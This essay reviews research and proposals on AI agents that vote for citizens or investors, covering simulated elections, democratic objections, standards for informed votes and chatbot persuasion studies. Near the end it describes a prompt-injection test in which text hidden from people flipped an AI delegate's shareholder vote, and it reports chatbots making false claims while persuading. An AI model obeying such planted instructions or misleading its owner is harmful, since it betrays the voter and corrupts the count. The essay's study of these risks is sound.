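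The most encouraging evidence on group results comes from *Generative AI voting* (2026), published in the journal EPJ Data Science. Majumdar, Elkind and Pournaras simulated 363 elections with language models and, for comparison, a simpler neural network:

- 21 used survey data from the American presidential elections of 2012, 2016 and 2020.
- 207 used a survey in which 3,314 people in Aarau, Switzerland, chose among five hypothetical projects.
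- 135 used Aarau's real 2023 vote on 33 local projects, with personal details from 505 of the voters.

The researchers gave six language models facts about each voter, such as age, politics and the kinds of project they liked, and had each model fill in a ballot for that voter. They checked what share of the voter's preferences between pairs of options also appeared in the model's ballot. That share averaged 84.5% in the American elections, 28% in the Aarau survey and under 6% in the real Aarau vote.

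The projects that won with the agents' ballots matched those that won with human ballots much better than the individual ballots matched each other, especially under proportional voting rules. The usual rule funds the most popular projects until the money runs out. The equal shares rule gives every voter an equal part of the budget, to be spent only on projects that voter supported. Under equal shares and another proportional rule, the winners matched those from human ballots by 69.9% on average, which was 31.6% better than under the usual rule. When the researchers compared the same number of winners from each rule, equal shares was still 22.8% better.

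Another test used agents as stand-ins for people likely to stay home. In a group of 252 voters, 126 showed little political engagement. Agents for 94 of those 126 repaired up to 50% more of the damage from their absence than agents for randomly chosen voters.

Majumdar and colleagues trace much of this resilience to equal shares. Cheap projects need so few supporters that 84% of the winners stayed the same even when 80% of voters were missing. A rule whose results change little when ballots are missing will probably tolerate many bad ballots too. That helps a town choosing among 33 projects, but not a national vote on a tariff, which has only one winner.

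The study also compares agents only with the ballots people cast, so it supports copying those ballots and provides no evidence about informed votes. Majumdar and colleagues don't propose agents for people who abstain on purpose. They leave open whether an agent should learn only from what its owner discloses or also from expert opinion.

### What citizens would lose

Lazar and Manuali (2025), in *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy*, ask what would be lost even if agents predicted people's votes well. They grant that faithful agents might offer some of the benefits of direct democracy for no more effort than electing politicians, and they think the experiment is worth running. But they conclude that language models should be kept well away from formal decisions.

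One of Lazar and Manuali's complaints is that these systems fix preferences at one moment. An agent that surveyed Ana in January may still be voting on her January opinions in October. This is mainly a problem for agents that copy current preferences, and Lazar and Manuali accept that repeated conversations could solve it. An informed agent would update her beliefs without asking her, but it would still use the values she had in January.

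Lazar and Manuali are more worried about losing the exchanges through which citizens change one another's minds. When people argue face to face, they may move toward each other's views, which makes compromise easier and which Lazar and Manuali also consider valuable in itself. Political conflict brings out facts that one side would rather hide, and leaders sometimes propose things nobody had thought to ask for. Agents that only process existing preferences would not bring out such facts or make such proposals.

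This counts against both kinds of agent, but more against the informed kind. If Ana's agent follows her current preferences, she has less reason to argue with her neighbors, but she still can, and the agent can learn her new opinion afterward. An informed agent acts on an estimate of what she would think before she has formed that opinion. In the Korean reactor study, such estimates wrongly predicted which side would have the majority.

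Lazar and Manuali also argue that people can't develop civic virtue by leaving politics to a machine. How much this matters depends on what the agent replaces. If Ana stops voting in elections and referendums, she loses the habit of voting, whether her agent follows her current preferences or her informed ones. But she gives up nothing she does now if the agent votes on 400 bills a year that only legislators currently vote on. Reviewing its votes might even involve her more in politics, though experience with Habermolt suggests that few owners would review them.

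The last problem is that losers may find it harder to accept defeat. In an ordinary election, they can see that more people voted the other way, which gives them a clear reason to accept the result. Lazar and Manuali doubt that people could reasonably accept losing to AI agents. This seems too strong for agents that copy citizens' current preferences. A simple majority still decides the result, and losers who doubt it can ask the winners whether it is what they wanted.

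Informed votes would be much harder to accept. Suppose 54% of citizens support the tariff but 52% of their agents vote against it. The supporters lose despite being the majority, and some of their own agents voted against the tariff. Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *Position*, cite research showing that people are more willing to accept results they dislike when they think the process was fair and inclusive. They want AI to help citizens deliberate but leave the choices to citizens.

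### Would people feel heard?

Ahlstrom-Vij values voting only as a means to popular rule, which he thinks is good because it makes government more likely to follow people's preferences. If modelled democracy does that better without anything we would call voting, he would rather give up the definition of democracy that requires votes. This reply depends on the argument from regret, which is supposed to show that informed preferences are people's real ones. It also doesn't answer those who think taking part in politics is itself part of a good life.

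Ahlstrom-Vij takes the worry about people who lose the vote more seriously. In his example, a country responds to a protest movement by holding a vote on its demands, and the model finds that an informed majority opposes them. He thinks the movement's members will still feel that someone listened, because each of them will have had a long conversation about what they believe and why, which no ballot paper offers. He cites research by Tom Tyler suggesting that people will follow decisions that go against them if they feel that those in charge have listened.

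The interviews might well make people feel heard. But people expect a vote, unlike a comment at a public hearing, to count as they cast it. A citizen who explains her support for the tariff at length and then learns that the model counted her as nearly half a vote against it may feel worse than if nobody had asked. The interview also includes a political quiz and feedback on how much she knows, which some people won't enjoy. Ahlstrom-Vij offers no evidence from people who have lost an election this way, though a low-stakes trial could provide some.

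### Who would still study politics?

Citizens have little practical reason to study the issues, since one vote rarely changes the result. Ahlstrom-Vij thinks modelled democracy would give them another reason to do so, because people who want to act on their real preferences would have to find out what those are.

But his method also removes a reason to study, because Ana would add 0.55 of a vote for the tariff however well she did on the quiz. Studying would change her contribution only through a tiny effect on the model's overall estimates. If many people stopped studying, the model's estimates of what informed voters want would be based on fewer well-informed people.

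A personal agent that works from Ana's own reasons avoids this second problem, because it doesn't infer her vote from other people's. But it still gives her little reason to read about tariffs, and if she reads less, she is less able to notice when it gets the facts wrong. An agent that votes as she currently would preserves her incentive to read and may strengthen it slightly, since one afternoon of reading about trade could improve its votes on a dozen bills.

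### Campaigning to people or to models

If agents copy their owners' current preferences, parties still have to persuade people. In *The AI Democracy Dilemma*, Altman (2026) imagines a 2029 referendum campaign in which AI-generated personas pose as worried mothers and retired soldiers in thousands of online forums. Agents that copy current preferences would pass on the effects of such a campaign and might prolong them. A false story that reached Ana the day before her yearly interview could affect her agent's votes for the next twelve months.

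Informed voting would make some lies pointless, because the agents would correct them. Ahlstrom-Vij expects that parties would appeal to modelled preferences and that movements built on ignorance would lose attention. He admits that this depends on how well parties can predict the model. If they can't, they will learn what voters supposedly want only after each election and spend the next few years adjusting.

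Politicians might also stop explaining the facts to the citizens who most need an explanation. A party that explained the tariff's effect on wages to Ana would gain nothing, because the model already treats her as if she knew it. The party would do better to win over the people who pass the quiz, since the model extends their opinions to everyone who resembles them.

Parties would have reason to influence what personal voting agents read, such as economic forecasts, summaries of bills and news reports. Lazar and Manuali warn that when the stakes are high, people will try to manipulate the models that combine citizens' views, for example by hiding instructions in the text. Hidden instructions could also work on voting agents, and a campaign that deceived a widely used model could gain hundreds of thousands of votes at once.

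### Checking a vote that nobody cast

Copied votes are fairly easy to audit. Election officials could ask 2,000 randomly chosen citizens to vote for themselves, without seeing their agents' votes, and then compare each pair. If 10% of the pairs differed, officials could estimate the agents' net effect on total support to within about 1.4 percentage points. Some differences would come from owners like Tom, whose answers change from day to day, but a consistent lean in one direction would stand out.

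The same audit can't show whether informed votes are right. Agents that cast them are supposed to disagree with their owners sometimes, so if 10% of the votes differ, those differences could be corrections, mistakes, or a mix of both. Telling them apart would require knowing how each citizen would have voted with accurate knowledge, which nobody has observed.

Officials could give the 2,000 citizens a balanced briefing and ask them to vote again. This may be the best test available, but the result would depend on who wrote the briefing and how long people spent on it, and briefing everyone would make the agents unnecessary. Officials could also wait a few years and compare wages with the agents' forecasts. That would help show whether the agents were right about the tariff, but not whether Ana would have changed her mind.

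Ahlstrom-Vij relies on comparing models instead. His three referendum models agree, which is some reassurance, but they all used the same survey and the same four quiz questions, so they could share an error, much as Kohli's nine language models did.

Ordinary elections can also fail to reflect what people want, as he reminds his critics, but officials can recount ballots, and people can testify that someone stopped them from voting. A party that lost an election decided by informed votes would have to argue that the model should have held different traits fixed or used a different forecast. The winners would defend the model's choices, and neither side could settle the dispute by pointing to votes people had cast.

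## Who should set the standard, and can an agent inform a vote without replacing it?

Before an agent can cast Ana's informed vote, someone has to decide which facts count, whose forecasts to believe and how far her values may change. That could be the company that makes the agent, the government, a panel of citizens or Ana herself.

An agent could also use what it knows to advise Ana and leave the vote to her. In one international survey, about half of the respondents wanted AI to advise on community decisions in this way, and fewer than 4% wanted it to decide for them. But chatbots that discuss politics are also good at changing people's minds, so it can be hard to tell whether an agent has informed its owner or persuaded her.

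### Four candidates for the job

The company that builds the agent is the easiest choice, because it has to settle most of these questions to build a product at all, and it can fix a bad rule within days. But it may have a stake in the bills, and its customers can't easily see what it has decided. Fund managers already rely on companies for similar judgments. They vote on thousands of shareholder proposals a year and buy over 90% of their voting advice from two firms, ISS and Glass Lewis, which critics accuse of slanted, one-size-fits-all recommendations. JPMorgan is reportedly replacing such advisers with an AI system, Proxy IQ, to vote $7 trillion of its clients' assets. In *I Built Myself an AI Delegate*, a political scientist who built a similar system points out that someone still has to choose the principles it follows.

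A government could publish one standard for every company's agents. Citizens could challenge it in court or vote out the people who wrote it, but they would cast those votes through agents that follow the government's standard. A government that wanted the tariff could, without lying about wages, require agents to tell voters about factory jobs and allow the agents to leave out prices.

A randomly chosen panel of citizens could set the standard for voting agents after hearing from experts who disagree. Its members would have no election to win or software to sell. *Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives* discusses a similar proposal by Zingales, Hart and Landemore for "investor assemblies", in which about 150 shareholders would debate the ethical trade-offs and write guidelines for a fund's managers. But the people who accept an invitation may differ from those who decline, and a lobbyist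 would have only 150 people to win over on a panel of that size. Small groups could also go unheard, since a group that makes up 2% of the population would have no members on about one panel in twenty.

Ana knows better than any of these bodies why she cares about wages. But if she sets the standard, she may pick sources that confirm what she already believes, so her informed vote would never differ from her current one. She also may not choose a standard at all. When the asset manager Vanguard let investors pick a voting policy in a pilot program, 2% of those eligible signed up. If citizens behaved the same way, whoever wrote the default settings would set the standard for the other 98%.

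So it makes sense to divide the job of setting the standard. Ana could decide what she cares about and how far the agent may go beyond what she has said. A panel could choose the default settings and forecasts, which owners could change. The government could make companies publish their rules and let outsiders test the agents. Nobody would control the whole standard, though parts of the process could still be abused, such as the choice of which experts speak to the panel.

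### Do people want delegates or trustees?

*Citizens’ Preferences for Representation Styles* (Martini and Marzi, 2026) analyzes a survey of about 15,000 people in eight European countries. Respondents were about evenly split on whether a member of parliament who disagrees with their party's voters should follow the voters, as a delegate, or their own judgment, as a trustee. On a scale from 0 to 10, 42% leaned toward a delegate, 43% leaned toward a trustee and 15% chose the midpoint. Support for delegates was highest in Belgium, at 52%, and support for trustees was highest in Britain, at 56%.

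These answers seem to depend partly on how well people think politics is working. People most satisfied with democracy scored about a point closer to the trustee end than the least satisfied, after adjusting for things like education and ideology. Voters for populist parties leaned more toward delegates. If people give representatives more freedom when they trust the system, what they want from a voting agent might also change after a good year or a scandal.

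Politicians are much less divided. Mongrain, Junius and Brack found in *As you wish?* that the vast majority of members of parliament in 13 countries preferred to act as trustees, which leaves citizens who want delegates poorly represented.

An American experiment suggests that many people mostly want representatives to agree with them. Wake Up To Politics' *What We Lose When We Always Think We've Won* describes how Michael Barber, Ryan Davis and Adam Dynes asked people how a congressman should vote on issues such as gun control, abortion and taxes. Respondents' answers matched the congressman's conscience 52% of the time, his district's view 60% of the time and their own opinion 66% of the time, and one answer could match more than one of these. When the congressman supported a policy and his district opposed it, 60% of respondents who supported the policy wanted him to vote for it, compared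 with 25% of those who opposed it. *Delegate, Trustee, or Personal* (2026) warns that surveys about delegates and trustees can confuse people's principles with the results they want.

A congressman can't vote the way each of his constituents would like, but a personal agent has only one constituent. Ana's agent could always vote the way she would like, even when her side loses. These surveys don't show whether she would want it to follow her current opinion or the one she would have if she knew more.

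The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) asked more directly about AI. It surveyed 1,103 people in 69 countries about how they would like their communities to make decisions. While 49.7% wanted an AI that helps them understand the issues while they decide, 8.4% wanted a human to decide for them and 3.7% wanted an AI to decide for them. Even when asked to assume that AI decides more accurately than people, 65.8% said it should never decide the rules everyone lives under.

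CIP doesn't present the results as a representative poll. It recruited respondents online, and two-thirds of them were under 35. Some may also have imagined one AI running the community rather than an agent that each citizen controls. More people accepted AI in narrower roles, with 26.6% willing to let it represent their arguments and 9.5% willing to let it attend a meeting in their place.

Helping people understand an issue still requires a standard for what to include. In the same survey, 77% said they would be more likely to take part in a decision if an AI sent them a report on how the decision would affect their household. Ana would learn from such a report that the tariff makes her job safer, but it might not mention the town's wages, which she is basing her vote on.

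### Choosing a standard without being informed

If Ana sets the standard, she has to rely on what she knows now. Suppose she thinks she is right about nearly every economic bill, so she tells her agent to copy her views. But better information would change her vote on three bills out of ten, and if she knew that, she would ask for informed votes instead. Should the agent use the setting she chose or the one she would choose if informed?

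If the agent uses the informed setting, someone has to decide what Ana would need to know to choose a setting well. She could pick that person, but she would again be relying on her current knowledge. Giving her more information at each step doesn't solve this, because someone first has to decide which information is relevant.

The best reply is that Ana's authority over her vote never depended on being informed, although what she knows affects whether she chooses well. If she may cast an uninformed vote, she may also choose her agent's settings without being fully informed, just as people can hire a lawyer without knowing the law, and she needs nobody's approval to do so.

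In CIP's survey, at least 45% of every demographic group agreed with a similar reason for keeping decisions away from AI, that people should decide because "we humans are the ones affected". Ana's authority covers only her own vote. Being affected by the tariff gives her no special authority over it, since it also affects families in other towns, and they have votes too.

*Democracy on Mars 3*, an essay that uses an imaginary Martian colony to rethink democracy, gives a more practical reason to let uninformed people vote. People who know little about policy still know a lot about their own lives and needs. If only experts could vote, the government would lose that information, and leaders would have less reason to care about everyone else.

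This reply works only if Ana understands what she is authorizing. If a company describes a setting as "votes like you, only smarter" and she thinks this means the agent will copy her, she hasn't agreed to any corrections. She needs to know what the setting does, but that is much easier to learn than trade economics. The company could show her a few past bills on which the settings would have produced different votes, and then let her choose.

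The citizen might still choose badly, just as she might vote badly, so she should be able to change the setting easily when she learns more.

### Designs that combine current and informed preferences

Several designs let an agent use what it knows while its owner keeps some control. Their results differ on the tariff, which Ana supports because of a mistaken belief, and on groundwater permits, which she has never thought about.

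| What the agent does | Tariff | Groundwater permits |
|---|---|---|
| Asks when it is unsure of her view | Votes yes without asking | Asks her |
| Combines her values with facts from an agreed source | Votes no | Votes by her values if they apply to the bill |
| Reports when her current and informed votes differ | Tells her about wages and lets her decide | Has no current vote to compare, so it needs another rule |
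| Challenges her during training | Votes no if she has said she would oppose a tariff that cut local pay | Depends on whether the interview covered similar questions |
| Idealizes only as far as she has allowed | Votes no if she has allowed factual corrections, otherwise yes | Depends on her rule for bills on which she has no view |

In their AI Frontiers essay, Schneier and Sanders suggest that an agent could vote without consulting its owner when the owner's past behavior makes their position clear, and ask questions when it doesn't. Buterin also proposed in February 2026 that agents ask when they are unsure. This wouldn't have to take much time, since an agent unsure about 5% of 400 bills a year would ask 20 questions.

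But Ana's agent is sure that she supports the tariff, so it would never bring up wages. To catch her mistake, it would also have to ask her whenever it expects that learning a fact would change her vote.

The agent may also misjudge how well it can predict Ana's answers. Schneier and Sanders suggest that an agent guess its owner's answers and check them with the owner, so that both learn how often it needs to ask. A few correct guesses don't prove much, though, because an agent that gets a quarter of Ana's votes wrong would still pass ten checks in a row about one time in eighteen.

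If the agent instead takes values from Ana and facts from a source they have agreed on, such as an independent budget office, Ana can more easily tell whether they disagree because the agent misunderstood what she wants or because she doubts the forecast. However, a national forecast may not cover her town.

*Democracy on Mars 3* also raises the deeper problem that people's moral and factual beliefs are hard to separate. When Ana says the factory provides good jobs, she may be thinking of pay, security, or the pride people take in the work. A budget office can forecast pay, but an agent that looked only at pay might leave out much of what she meant. The essay suggests that a long conversation may be the best way to find out what is behind a belief like this.

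An agent that reports differences could remind Ana that she supports the tariff because of wages, tell her that the forecast shows wages falling, and ask if she still wants to vote yes. *Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives* similarly suggests studying how an agent might show investors the conclusions they could reach with more information, which the investors could then accept or reject.

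This respects Ana's authority better than an automatic correction, because she makes the decision herself. The agent should explain its reasons, since just telling her that her "informed vote" is no would present a prediction as a fact about her. Considering the messages would also take her over three hours a year if her current and informed votes differed on a tenth of 400 bills and she spent five minutes on each message.

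### Arguing with an agent before it votes

An agent could save some of those messages by asking harder questions when it first gets to know Ana. In the Stanford class that Free Systems describes, two students whose agents matched all ten of their votes had told the agents to press them harder. One began with a paragraph about issues she cared about, including labor and inequality. After about twenty questions, she noticed the agent kept returning to subjects she had already covered, so she told it to ask ten questions that would be really hard for her. It moved on to gun control and healthcare. The other student answered only a handful of questions before telling his agent to challenge his answers. The agent occasionally summarized what it had learned, and he could respond.

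Ana's agent might ask whether she would still support a tariff that lowered pay in her town. If she said no, the agent would have her own instruction to vote against such a tariff and wouldn't need to guess what a better-informed Ana would want. It would still have to be right about the tariff's effect on wages and ask about her other reasons for supporting it.

The agent can't anticipate every such question. Owners could help by asking it, as another student did, what it has assumed about them and how it would vote on subjects they haven't discussed.

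Arguing with Ana could also change her views. The second student's agent matched the answers he had given on ten proposals a week before their debate, so the debate doesn't seem to have moved the agent away from his earlier opinions on those proposals. But he was one student, and he had asked to be challenged.

Ana could also decide in advance how much idealization to allow. She might tell her agent to correct her facts on economic bills, copy her views on abortion, and never assume that her values have changed. A third student did something similar in five long answers that gave the rules to apply, the evidence to use, and the exceptions. His framework for emissions also covered deforestation, but he kept it separate from other environmental and social questions about companies.

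These limits would still apply when the agent couldn't reach her, but many bills fit more than one category. A bill that lets factories hire more foreign workers is about both wages and immigration. The agent should ask her about such bills or use the more restrictive setting. Her instructions could also expire after a year unless she renewed them, so the agent wouldn't be following a choice she had forgotten.

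### A right to correct that few people use

The ability to correct an agent at any time may not be enough to give its owner control over it. On Habermolt, users can edit their agent's notes, opinions and rankings whenever they like. Each week the platform emails them about one of the agent's recent actions, favoring those that another model rates as most likely to misrepresent them. Even so, Low and colleagues found that only 8 of the 91 users whose agents had submitted opinions through the platform had ever revised one.

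This doesn't show that the other 83 were satisfied. About eight users would have made a revision if everyone had checked and 9% had found something to change, or if only one in ten had checked but 90% would have found something had they looked. A company that treats silence as consent can't tell which of these happened.

Low and colleagues suggest prompting users while they are on the site and contacting them more urgently when the risk of misrepresentation is high. They also want users to say whether the agent got something wrong or they have changed their minds. For a voting agent, an error would show that it had failed to copy its owner, while a change of mind might mean that it had kept her informed.

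Corrections also come too late for past decisions. On Habermolt, corrections mostly updated the agent's notes, which could improve its later opinions, but the platform had no way to apply them to similar debates the agent had already joined. The more an agent does, the more its owner has to fix. Elections generally don't let people change a vote after the count, so a voting agent should show Ana its planned votes beforehand. It could also ask her to approve a random sample each month, which would measure its accuracy better than waiting for complaints.

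### When informing becomes persuading

An agent that explains a bill to Ana might also push her toward one side. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments in which 76,977 British adults each talked, for about nine minutes on average, with one of 19 language models instructed to argue for one side of a political issue. The conversations typically moved people's opinions 9.4 points toward the model's side on a 100-point scale, compared with people who had no such conversation. The most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move opinions by an estimated 15.9 points, and by 26.5 points among people who started out opposed. In a follow-up on one model, 36% to 42% of the effect remained a month later.

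These shifts are about as large as the information effects that Bartels and Althaus estimated for individuals, though the comparison is rough because the scales differ. A designer therefore can't conclude that an agent has informed its owners just because their opinions changed by ten points.

The models were most persuasive when they used a lot of facts. Telling a model to focus on facts and evidence made it 27% more persuasive than telling it to be as persuasive as possible. Knowing more about the person added less than half a point on average, so knowing about Ana might not make an agent much more persuasive.

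The models that gave the most information tended to be less accurate. When researchers told one version of GPT-4o to emphasize information, fact-checking rated 62% of its claims as accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Telling another model to make things up didn't make it more persuasive, so the errors were probably a side effect of making so many claims.

*AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) describes similar experiments that Lin and colleagues ran around real elections. In 2024, more than 2,300 Americans talked with a chatbot that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Support for the chatbot's candidate rose by two or three points on a 100-point scale, and about a third of the change lasted a month. The effect was more than ten points on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalize psychedelic drugs. Voting agents would mostly deal with bills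 and measures of this kind, so that result may be the better guide to how much influence they would have.

Chatbots that argued for right-leaning candidates made more false claims than those that argued for left-leaning ones, even when instructed to stick to facts. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) reports the same pattern in experiments around elections in Canada and Poland. A voting agent might therefore mislead some owners more than others without anyone intending it.

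These results may overstate the influence of an agent whose job is to explain, because the chatbots were trying to persuade people. Outside a paid study, many people would also lose interest within nine minutes. But participants in the election experiments knew the AI would try to persuade them, and Ana might be less careful with an agent she thinks is only explaining.

A citizen can't rely on her debating skills to protect her from a persuasive agent. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) found that AI was more persuasive than ordinary people, the best performers from a persuasion tournament, and elite debaters, including four world champions.

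Warning people that a model is biased may protect them, but it can also make them less willing to accept correct information. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, ChatGPT tried to persuade people who held mistaken ideas about economics to accept the consensus among academic economists. It was less persuasive when they saw it as politically biased. If Ana heard that her agent leaned left, she might reject an accurate forecast about wages.

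Checking each fact isn't enough either, because arguments built on accurate claims "can still mislead by omission", as David Rand, a senior researcher on both of the large 2025 studies, told AIhub. An agent could truthfully tell Ana only that the tariff would raise pay at the factory, or only that it would lower pay at firms that buy imported parts. She needs to know the combined effect to judge what would happen to wages in the town.

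*Democracy on Mars 3* asks where helping people face contradictions in their own thinking becomes persuasion. There may be no exact line, but an agent can stay well short of persuasion by telling Ana only facts that affect the reasons she has given, unless she asks for more. The most persuasive setups in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments made about 22 factual claims per conversation. Ana may need only one, the expected effect on local wages, along with its source and how uncertain it is.

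Designers could test for persuasion by having two models with different political leanings explain the same forecast to randomly chosen owners. If the owners' votes depended on which model wrote the explanation, the wording would be influencing their votes, not just the facts.

### Testing agents on shareholder votes

Shareholder votes would be a safer place to try these designs than public elections. Companies hold many of them every year, and small investors already leave most decisions to fund managers. An investor who dislikes the result can also sell the shares more easily than Ana can leave her country over a tariff.

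Some funds already let investors choose a general voting policy, such as one that favors environmental goals. An agent could follow more detailed principles. *Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives* gives the example of someone who usually supports climate proposals but makes exceptions for the industry they work in. The agent could explain each vote, especially unexpected ones, and update its instructions when the investor disagrees.

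*I Built Myself an AI Delegate* describes a political scientist's test of a voting agent that ran on Claude Opus 4.5. His principles included a preference for transparency and a distrust of concentrated power. He gave the agent a proposal asking Microsoft to report on human rights risks in its AI systems, and it recommended voting no for much the same reasons he would have given. He then added a message to the proposal, invisible to people but readable by the model, claiming that major investors supported the proposal and instructing the agent to vote for it. The agent switched to yes. He says advanced models often catch this trick, but not always.

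He also wrote instructions for a second system based on ISS's voting principles and tested it on 35 real proposals. Its votes matched ISS's more than 90% of the time, but small changes to the instructions, such as emphasizing "long-term shareholder value" over "stakeholder accountability", noticeably changed that rate. Rewritten proposals persuaded this system much less often than one without the ISS principles, which suggests that clear principles make an agent harder to manipulate. He still got the system to support one controversial proposal by adding a section claiming that large investors backed the idea.

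He recommends treating AI as one adviser among several and warning users when small changes in a proposal's wording would change the AI's recommendation. The same warning would help Ana, because a vote that depends on wording may reflect neither her current preference nor her informed one.

Funds could go further by randomly assigning each willing investor to an agent that copies their views, one that corrects their facts, or one that reports differences and lets them decide. A sample of the investors could then study some of the proposals and cast their own votes. This would show which agents best predicted informed votes, how many investors read the reports, and whether the explanations pushed them toward the model's default.

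Some results might not carry over to politics. Shareholders' votes count in proportion to the money they invest, so a fund might tolerate errors that mostly affect small investors, but an election should protect every citizen's vote equally. Many investors also share the goal of a good return, which probably makes their informed votes easier to predict than Ana's.
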